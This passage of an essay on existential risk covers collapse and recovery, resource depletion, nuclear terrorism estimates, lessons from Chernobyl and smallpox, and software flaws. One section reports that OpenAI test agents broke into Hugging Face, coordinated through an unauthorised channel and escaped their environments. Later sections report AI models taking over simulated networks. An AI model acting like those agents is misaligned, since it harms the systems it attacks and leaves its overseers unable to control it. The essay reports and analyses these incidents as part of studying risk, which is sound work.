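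Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compares recent data with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. In the original "business as usual" scenario, resource shortages end growth. A second version starts with twice the resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, innovation limits the damage to a moderate decline, and in the "stabilised world" scenario, people also deliberately limit growth.

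In earlier comparisons, the business-as-usual scenario had fitted the data best. In an article for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 study, Herrington wrote that the pollution and technology scenarios now fitted best. She could not tell which of the two was closer, because they diverge significantly only after 2020. In both, growth in industry, farming and welfare stops fairly soon, but only the pollution scenario ends in collapse. Her results are therefore weak evidence that resource shortages will cause a collapse. The data also cover only the years of growth, so they don't test the model's predictions for the decline.

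A blog post, *Limits to Growth Update*, describes a cruder check by Berndt Warm, who used vehicle production as a stand-in for industrial output. He found signs of the predicted slowdown, though it was later and more gradual than in some World3 scenarios. Vehicle production can level off for many reasons, including people already having enough cars, so his finding adds little evidence for the predicted slowdown.

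BP's statistical review for 2021 put the world's proved coal reserves at about 1,070 billion tonnes, enough for 139 years at the 2020 rate of production. Companies can profitably extract this coal with modern machinery, but much of it would be out of reach for people with picks and hand pumps. Early industry needed far less coal, however. If survivors of a collapse could reach only 1 per cent of the reserves, it would last about 700 years at the rate at which Britain mined coal in 1800, though a growing economy would use it up sooner.

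Unlike coal, metals are not destroyed by use, but they do get scattered and mixed. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, report that the European Union recycles about 24 per cent of its metals. A single steel alloy may contain up to twenty elements, many in tiny amounts that are hard to separate. Mining is laborious too, since producing a kilogram of copper from 1 per cent ore means digging up and crushing 100 kilograms of rock. The recycling rate is low partly because new metal is cheap, so it doesn't measure how much survivors could salvage if they had no alternative.

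### Restarting industry

A collapse, meaning the loss of industrial civilisation without human extinction, is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that societies might restore what they had lost, remain diminished for centuries before recovering, or permanently lose the conditions for recovery. Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) examines how a collapse might become an existential catastrophe.

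Ord thinks rebuilding civilization would probably be easier than building it the first time. Survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals. They could rework iron from ruined cities instead of smelting ore, and abandoned mines would let them reach coal that eighteenth-century miners could not. The amount of scrap is enormous, since the world now makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year, roughly what Britain would have made in 9,000 years at its 1800 rate of iron production.

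The scrap would not last indefinitely. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025), a pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that much of the metal ever refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years. This rough figure comes from a popular book, according to which stainless-steel pans would still be solid then. Arepo adds that if survivors recycled their metal every ten years and lost 5 per cent each time, half of it would be gone in about 130 years. They would need working mines by then, so salvage helps most when recovery is quick.

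Fuel is the harder problem for survivors of a collapse. Fossil fuels supply about 80 per cent of the power that machines use today, according to Halloy and colleagues, and one large power station can deliver as much power as 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels. Survivors would at first be unable to make electronic-grade silicon, which must have impurities below one part in a billion. Water wheels and windmills are much easier to build, but they don't provide the heat for smelting iron or firing cement.

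Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. It might still be possible, since charcoal can replace coal in smelting, as it does in part of Brazil's iron industry, and many Europeans ran vehicles on gas made from wood during the Second World War. But trees grow slowly and compete with crops for land, so an industry based on charcoal would probably stay small for a long time.

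The researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined different extinction rates and recovery times to estimate the chance that survivors who had lost even agriculture would eventually recover industry. As an illustration, if recovery took 10,000 years, the survivors would have an 11 per cent chance of dying out first at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a 1.1 per cent chance at 1 in 870,000. These rates are the upper limits on natural extinction risk given earlier, and a few scattered groups might be more vulnerable than either implies. Rodriguez has since marked the work as outdated and considers its conclusion too optimistic.

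MacAskill gives humanity at least a 95 per cent chance of recovering from such a catastrophe with today's resources, and less than 90 per cent if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. He counts this as a reason to leave coal in the ground. These estimates rest on very little evidence. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, but industry began only once, in a country with plenty of coal, so we can't tell from history whether coal was necessary.

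No one knows how much knowledge would survive a collapse. *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (2020) uses the number of books in the Library of Congress to represent humanity's knowledge. It fits most of its inputs to past data but leaves two free to vary, including the rate at which knowledge is lost.

### Repeated passes through the window

As in "easy nukes", the window reopens once a collapsed civilisation has rebuilt. Suppose each pass through the window ends in safety with probability *s*, in collapse with probability *c*, and otherwise in extinction. Let *g* be the probability that humanity recovers, given that a collapse has happened. Without that condition, the chance of collapse would be counted twice.

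Let *P* be the probability of eventual safety. Humanity either succeeds on this pass, or collapses, recovers and faces the same odds again, so *P* = *s* + *cgP*. Solving for *P* gives

eventual safety = *s* / (1 − *cg*)

If *s* is 0.7, *c* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.9, the result is 0.7/0.82, or 85 per cent. The possibility of trying again adds 15 percentage points to the 70 per cent chance of succeeding now. Raising *g* to MacAskill's 95 per cent adds only one more point.

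But if resources run down, later passes will be harder. Suppose each window lasts *f* times as long as the one before, with the same hazard rate, and two-thirds of failures are still collapses. The chance of safety is then 0.7^*f* on the second pass and 0.7^(*f*²) on the third.

| Each window compared with the last | Eventual safety, from now | Eventual safety, once a collapse has happened |
|---|---|---|
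| Same length | 85% | 77% |
| Twice as long | 80% | 51% |
| Four times as long | 74% | 22% |
| Sixteen times as long | 70% | 0.3% |

Depletion has little effect on the first column of results, which cannot fall below 70 per cent, the chance of getting through on the present pass. But it would make a collapse much worse. If every pass is alike, a collapse reduces humanity's chance of eventual safety by a tenth, because one collapse in ten is permanent. If each window is four times as long as the last, a collapse reduces that chance by about 70 per cent.

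Arepo's essay makes this argument using a multiplier he calls "friction". He assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that each collapse multiplies the length of the next window by the friction. The next table gives his results for a 120-year window, of which the present civilisation has already survived 80 years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Present civilisation | Next one, 1.4 times slower | Next one, 4 times slower | Next one, 16 times slower |
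|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 87% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | near 0 | near 0 |

Part of the drop has nothing to do with resources. A rebuilt civilisation would have to survive the whole 120 years, while the present one has only 40 left. At a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, starting again lowers the chance from 87 to 70 per cent, and friction of 1.4 lowers it further to 60. (Arepo's captions also overstate how quickly small frictions build up. At 1.4 per collapse, it takes four collapses for progress to become four times slower and eight for it to become sixteen times slower.)

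His inputs are guesses. He got the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to establish a Mars colony, and the 1.6 per cent from a rough calculation about Cold War near misses. The model also keeps the yearly risk the same however slowly a civilisation develops. If scarcity slowed the development of its weapons as much as its defences, the yearly risk might fall enough to offset the friction.

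Michael Dickens, commenting on the essay, questioned its central image of a civilisation that lives on apples and builds ever longer ladders to reach them. He argued that once people have rebuilt the long ladders, they are no worse off than before, so depletion hinders recovery but not what comes afterwards. Arepo accepted that the image was misleading but kept his thesis. Who is right depends on whether a rebuilt civilisation would have good substitutes for what its predecessor used up. Nuclear and solar power could replace coal once people knew how to build them again, but phosphorus washed into the sea would remain expensive to recover.

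Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses in ten imagined futures, each lasting a thousand years. An active civilisation uses a fixed amount of its resources every year, and it collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, it recovers part of its original stock. In the "Wild West" scenario, 700 units of resources last 467 years at 1.5 units a year, if no disaster comes first. After 70 dormant years, the survivors recover 70 units, which last 47 years, so from then on they spend more time collapsed than active.

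Across the ten futures, civilisations were active for 38 to 100 per cent of the time. The speed of depletion and the fraction of resources recovered had the most consistent effects. This is partly because exhaustion always causes collapse in the simulation, and Blanco and colleagues chose most of the inputs to suit each scenario's story. The simulation also has no extinctions, so it can't show the chance of eventual safety.

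*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two online calculators for estimating that chance. In both, humanity counts as safe only once it has settled other star systems, a stricter test than closing the window. The simpler calculator uses the same odds for every civilisation, as in the formula above. The fuller one has about 65 inputs, lets the odds change after each collapse, and includes setbacks that delay progress by only a few years. The post gives pessimistic and optimistic results, and a third set based on inputs from David Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after catastrophes.

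| | Pessimistic | Denkenberger | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety from today | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| After a fall to early industry | 25% | 57% | 69% |
| After a fall to pre-industrial life | 22% | 45% | 59% |
| Share of today's chance lost in a fall to pre-industrial life | 44% | 27% | 17% |

On these figures, preventing a collapse to pre-industrial life is about a sixth to nearly half as valuable as preventing extinction. Small setbacks matter far less. A non-nuclear war between great powers that only delayed progress would be 1.9 per cent as bad as extinction on the pessimistic inputs and 0.15 per cent as bad on the optimistic ones.

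The post calls its inputs guesses, and its pessimistic set is closer to its best guess. A more serious weakness is that the calculators have no separate stage for advanced AI, although the post suggests that building it would probably lead quickly to extinction, lasting safety, or a world much like the present one with a powerful new tool. A civilisation that had already survived building advanced AI might face less danger from it after a collapse, which would make its next pass easier in one respect even if its coal and copper were gone.

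## Nuclear terrorism, war and technological accidents

Most disasters would not cause a collapse, let alone extinction. A bomb that destroys part of a city, or an accident at a single laboratory, adds almost nothing to existential risk directly, but people's reactions can change the risk a great deal. They might go to war, start an arms race, lose faith in the institutions that keep other dangers in check, or accept controls they had long resisted.

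### Risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "risk factor" to mean anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it could not be one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the usual example of a war between great powers. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive, but it could push the countries fighting it to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund research into worse ones.

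A risk factor's contribution is the difference between the total risk with it and without it. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 25 per cent if the great powers go to war and 15 per cent if they don't, and the chance of war is 20 per cent. The total risk is then 17 per cent. Ruling out war would reduce the total to 15 per cent, so war contributes two percentage points, even if the fighting itself could never kill everyone.

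In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) describe existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is the weakness that makes a society likely to succumb, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. A war wrecks hospitals and makes governments stop sharing information, which leaves a society more vulnerable to a virus even though the virus is no more lethal. If that doubles vulnerability, the risk doubles too, even without a new weapon. The formula is only shorthand, since nobody can measure its three terms.

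War nearly always raises existential risk. Technological accidents are the most likely to lower it, because they expose a weakness without creating an enemy to fight. A terrorist nuclear attack could raise or lower the risk.

### How likely is nuclear terrorism?

To carry out a nuclear attack, a terrorist group has to get a bomb or the material for one, turn the material into a working weapon, and take it to a target and detonate it. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) estimated a probability for each step and considered four ways of getting the material.

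| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 per cent chance that an attempt yields a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn gave the group a 40 per cent chance of turning this into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6 per cent of attempts would end in an explosion. He assumed that two groups were capable of an attempt and that each had a 30 per cent chance of making one in any year. These figures imply 0.6 attempts a year, a 3.4 per cent yearly chance of an attack, and a 29 per cent chance over ten years.

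Bunn called his inputs one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. The known record suggested three to six attempts in fifteen years, or a 10 to 20 per cent yearly chance for each group, but he used a higher figure to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower figures, the ten-year risk is between 11 and 21 per cent. He also miscalculated the value of counterterrorism, estimating that removing a fifth of the groups and cutting the success rate of the others by 40 per cent would reduce the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 per cent. He had applied the 40 per cent cut to 3.4 per cent instead of to the 5.6 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The correct result is 15 per cent, so the policy would cut the risk by about half, rather than by two-thirds.

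Twenty years have passed without an attack. Bunn's estimate of 29 per cent per decade implied an even chance of that, so it is only weak evidence against the estimate. The steps before an attack provide a better test. His inputs imply about 2.4 successful acquisitions of a bomb or its material in twenty years, and less than a one in ten chance of none. There is no public evidence that any terrorist group has acquired either. Unless groups have done so in secret, his figures for attempts or thefts were probably too high.

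The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger is far smaller. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he lists twenty obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome, such as having to corrupt insiders and smuggle a device that weighs a ton or more. If they had a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each, which he considers generous, an attempt would succeed less than once in a million times. If the chance were one in three, the odds would be less than one in three billion. He also doubts that terrorists are trying very hard. A computer that al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan in 2001 showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work.

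Multiplying twenty probabilities makes the result extremely sensitive to each of them. If terrorists have an 87 per cent chance of overcoming each of Mueller's obstacles, the result is Bunn's 5.6 per cent, which is nearly 60,000 times higher than if they have a 50 per cent chance at each. The number of obstacles also depends partly on how one writes the list. Splitting one obstacle into two, each with a 50 per cent chance, halves the result without making the terrorists' job any harder.

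Mueller also multiplies the probabilities as if the obstacles were independent, but a group with the money and discipline to overcome ten of them is likely to overcome the next. Suppose 99 out of 100 groups have a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle and the remaining group has a 90 per cent chance. A randomly chosen group would then succeed about once in 800 attempts, over a thousand times more often than Mueller calculated. His argument is a good reason to think most plots would fail, but it can't show that the risk is one in a million.

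The most recent full official assessment, the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which the US Congress commissioned, gives no probability. The committee did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, and noted that states control almost all such weapons, the materials and the expertise. Terrorists would therefore need a state to help them, lose control of its stocks, or collapse. But the committee also thought more groups were probably becoming interested in nuclear or radiological devices, and the National Academies found that attention to the danger was waning. Fox News (2026) reported that in March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that al-Qaeda and ISIS still wanted to attack the United States but had become much less able to carry out complex attacks. In Bunn's model, this reduced ability would lower both the number of capable groups and their chance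 of success.

### After a single detonation

Mueller estimates that a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima would devastate about 1 per cent of New York's area. The effect on existential risk would depend almost entirely on how governments reacted.

The worst reaction to a terrorist nuclear attack would be a nuclear war. Since the material must have come from some state, the country under attack would look for a state to blame and might choose the wrong one. The National Academies' committee warned that certain apocalyptic and extremist groups "actively court retaliation to spark a wider war". The danger would be greatest if the bomb went off during a crisis between two nuclear powers, when each already expected the worst of the other.

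A detonation might also frighten governments into securing dangerous materials, as they have done with less provocation. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States paid to secure its former enemy's nuclear weapons and materials, and the attacks of September 2001 brought more money and attention to the effort. But the international summits on nuclear security ended in 2016, and by 2024 the committee was urging Congress not to let the effort lapse. A nuclear explosion would be harder to forget, but the attention it brought would probably fade too.

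On Ord's figures, tighter nuclear controls would reduce existential risk only slightly. His estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war comes to about 0.01 per cent per decade, so controls that halved it for ten years would remove 0.005 percentage points. If one nuclear war in a hundred led to an existential catastrophe, a detonation with a 1 in 200 chance of starting a nuclear war would add as much risk as the controls removed.

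The balance changes if the shock also leads governments to control engineered pathogens and advanced AI, where Ord thinks most of the risk lies. Cutting the total risk he estimates by a tenth for ten years would remove 0.18 percentage points of risk, and the detonation would need an 18 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war to cancel that. But an explosion caused by stolen uranium seems unlikely to lead to good rules for AI laboratories. Hasty controls can also create new dangers. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance that catches someone engineering a pandemic but also helps a totalitarian government hunt its opponents, or reveals the position of nuclear forces that were safe because nobody could find them.

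### War and rivalry

The Second World War shows how rivalry speeds up dangerous research. Nuclear fission was discovered only months before the war began in Europe, and in peacetime governments might have left it to university physicists for years. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one by July 1945. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May, so a race can go on even after the rival that prompted it has been defeated.

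Competition between countries can increase risk even without a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the mere belief that the United States and China are in an AI race could discourage safety precautions, hinder cooperation on other dangers, and increase the pressure to build autonomous weapons. A country that stops to test a system is the only one delayed, but the added safety benefits everyone, including its rival. Each side may therefore take risks that both would prefer to avoid.

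Rivalry also weakens the safeguards that countries run together. The National Academies' committee found that Russia, once a major partner in securing nuclear materials, was no longer one after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia were lapsing, and American intelligence agencies were under pressure to move staff from counterterrorism to great-power competition. A government that fears a rival has more reason to produce dangerous materials, just as it loses the means of checking how the rival secures its own.

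In the growth model described earlier, rivalry would therefore raise the risk by speeding up the spread of dangerous capabilities and slowing the growth of defence.

Rivals sometimes agree on safeguards after a scare. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both measures were easy to check. An agreement that nobody can verify, however, gives little protection while the rivalry lasts. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

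### Chernobyl and the last smallpox death

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about thirty people within months, and the authorities moved hundreds of thousands of people out of the contaminated area over the following years. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout.

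In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, whose control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them. In 1989, the companies that run nuclear power stations founded an association to inspect each other's plants. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it came into force in 1996.

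Much of this has lasted, but it did not prevent the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where the operator had prepared for too small a tsunami. The technology also remained in use after Chernobyl. The last reactor there ran until 2000, and Russia has kept several modified reactors of the same design in service.

In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a university laboratory that was studying it in Birmingham, England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above the laboratory, caught the disease and died in September. Her mother also caught it but survived. Investigators agreed that the virus had come from the laboratory, but how it reached Parker is still disputed.

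The World Health Organization had already been asking laboratories to destroy their smallpox stocks or hand them over, and Parker's death made it much harder to refuse. By 1984, only two laboratories officially held the virus, one American and one Soviet. That limit still stands more than forty years later. It has been easier to maintain than a general rule requiring careful work, because a laboratory without the virus cannot release it.

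Even so, the rule was incomplete. A senior Soviet scientist who later defected said that his country had kept producing smallpox for weapons. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. The rule also did not cover other diseases. In 2004, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and caused nine known infections. Both accidents led to lasting improvements, but mainly in the technology that had failed. Safeguards against newly engineered diseases raise further problems.

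### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate computing environments, communicated through an unauthorised channel. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

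The incident caused no reported deaths and was nowhere near a global catastrophe, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It matters for the window of vulnerability because the agents acted outside the company's control while it was trying to measure what they could do.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's copy of METR's report (2026). METR had already called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. By then, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

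Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that on 18 August, about five weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Another failure still occurred in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

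When training resumed, the most capable models used stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's own tests of this setup still found ways for agents to escape their environments, which the company said it had fixed. OpenAI promised to keep the restriction until better safeguards justified more access, but did not say what those safeguards would be.

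By 18 November, OpenAI had published rules for every stage from research to public release. EconoTimes reports that each model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. The company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. These delays did not stop capabilities from advancing. EconoTimes also reported on 18 November that OpenAI had placed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" category for the ability to improve AI systems.

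OpenAI acted faster than governments did after Chernobyl, but most of its measures were voluntary and it can reverse them. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The agreement that the White House later organised among major AI companies is not binding.

The courts might impose firmer limits. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking damages and a court order to change the company's practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet, and four months is too short a time to tell whether the new caution will last.

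### Whether small catastrophes prevent large ones

Shovelain and Turchin hoped that global risks would be self-limiting. In their model, smaller catastrophes tend to happen before larger ones, and one of them might stop technological progress before anyone can cause human extinction. A "smaller" catastrophe in this sense is still big enough to halt progress, so it would be far worse than Chernobyl or the Hugging Face attack. A weaker version of the claim is that lesser disasters frighten people into building protections in time.

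Both versions require small catastrophes to be much more common than large ones. Shovelain and Turchin cite an estimate by Willard Wells that they are two or three times as common. If so, there is still a 25 to 33 per cent chance that the large one comes first. Each small catastrophe must also have a good chance of ending the danger. Let *m* be the number of small catastrophes for every large one, and *q* the chance that a small one leads to lasting protection or stops the dangerous technology for good. If nothing else ends the danger,

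chance that the danger ends before the large catastrophe = *mq* / (1 + *mq*)

| Small catastrophes per large one | Each always ends the danger | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With Wells's ratio, even a catastrophe that always worked as a warning would leave a one in four chance of disaster. Small catastrophes that rarely change anything have to be very frequent to help, and each also does harm.

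People also need time to respond to small catastrophes before a large one happens. If the number of dangerous actors doubles every two years, as in Shovelain and Turchin's model, and small catastrophes are three times as common as large ones, they will typically start only about three years before the large one. If they are ten times as common, the warning time is six to seven years. Governments took about five years to concentrate the world's smallpox stocks in two laboratories, and eight to agree on a general treaty after Chernobyl. If the number of dangerous actors doubled every ten years instead, the warning times would be five times as long, and it would be much more reasonable to hope for a response in time.

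Shovelain and Turchin recognised part of this problem. If the number of actors grows too quickly, many small catastrophes could happen at once and together be as bad as a large one. They give the example of a "multipandemic", in which many people release different viruses, none of which could destroy civilisation alone. People would then learn very little from the first outbreak before the others arrived.

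A small catastrophe can also make a large one more likely. The First World War killed about 1 per cent of humanity, and governments founded the League of Nations to prevent another. But the war left resentments and weak states that helped bring about the Second, which killed about 3 per cent and produced the atomic bomb. A disaster big enough to halt technological progress would probably halt work on defences too, leaving the danger to return once the survivors had rebuilt.

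Finally, people can learn from smaller disasters only if the danger comes in different sizes, as pandemics and wars do. Some step risks have no smaller versions. If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, as Teller feared it might, no smaller fire would have warned the physicists at Los Alamos beforehand.

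## Biology and computer security: the gap between attack and defence

Software attacks and disease outbreaks can be small, and they happen often enough for researchers to measure how long people stay exposed. In both fields, the gap runs from the day an attack becomes usable to the day people have a defence in place. Computer security has the best data on how such gaps open and close, because specialists record tens of thousands of new software flaws every year. A computer attack is unlikely, however, to cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

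### The life of a software flaw

In *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh divided the life of a software flaw into stages. Programmers create the flaw, usually by accident, and the product goes on sale. Somebody discovers the flaw and tells others. The maker releases a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and news of the flaw spreads. At some point an attacker writes a tool that automates the attack, so people with little or no skill can carry it out. The flaw's life ends when hardly any computers still have it or when attackers lose interest.

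They followed flaws in three programs through the records of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of break-ins.

| Program | From fix to automated attack | Break-ins continued for |
|---|---|---|
| phf, a directory on web servers | about four months | over two and a half years |
| IMAP, a mail server | two months for one flaw, six days for another | a year or more |
| BIND, which looks up internet addresses | nearly two months | six months |

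Break-ins became common only after somebody had automated the attack, and by then a patch had been available for at least a month. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that administrators could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins by installing the patches. Their data leave out break-ins that victims didn't notice or report, so skilled attackers are probably under-represented.

In an essay excerpted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier counted the window as open until people have installed the patch, not just until the patch exists.

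Attackers have become much faster since the 1990s. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Defenders are still slow to install patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, of the flaws attackers were known to be using, 85 per cent were still unfixed 30 days after a patch came out, 47 per cent after 60 days, and 8 per cent after a year. On those figures, nearly all organisations were still exposed when the attacks began, and this was before AI models became good at finding flaws.

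### AI on both sides

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's skill at cyber attacks by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which used ten security professionals for comparison.

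Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both of AISI's trends. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version completed it in six of ten. But the network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

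AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

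The test still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, no human was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nevertheless considers the result a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a separate test on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

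The same skill helps defenders find flaws in their own software and fix them before anyone else discovers them. According to Airbus Protect (2026), Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defensive partners at first, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The initiative was worth more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

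The head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two about equally capable. AISI thinks that skill at cyber attacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a better general model from any company is likely to be better at cyber attacks too.

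Sceptics argue that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, because the release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI controls access to GPT-5.5 and can block users who misuse it, so its release was a much milder test than letting everyone download a model of that strength.

Finding more flaws also means more work for the people who install patches. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Verizon's figures suggest that most organisations were taking about two months. Some delay is sensible, since a hasty patch can itself break a hospital's computers. But attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes,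 so finding flaws quickly and installing patches slowly can leave people worse off for a while.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced models to when it becomes widely available. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

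Toner, who works on AI policy, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips and guarding the models closely. She accepts that terrorists might use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons, but objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Training the most capable model takes an enormous computing cluster, which governments can track. But a model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous after better ones appear, and within a couple of years it may run on a gaming laptop.

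She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by waiting to release a model that anyone can download. Researchers can also forecast the capability earlier, so that preparations start sooner. Either way, people have to use the extra time to build defences, for instance by training the companies that run water and power systems or stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this work societal adaptation, meaning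 anything that reduces the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread.

The length of exposure is then the time the defence takes minus the length of the buffer. If a defence takes 24 months and the buffer lasts six, people are exposed for 18 months.

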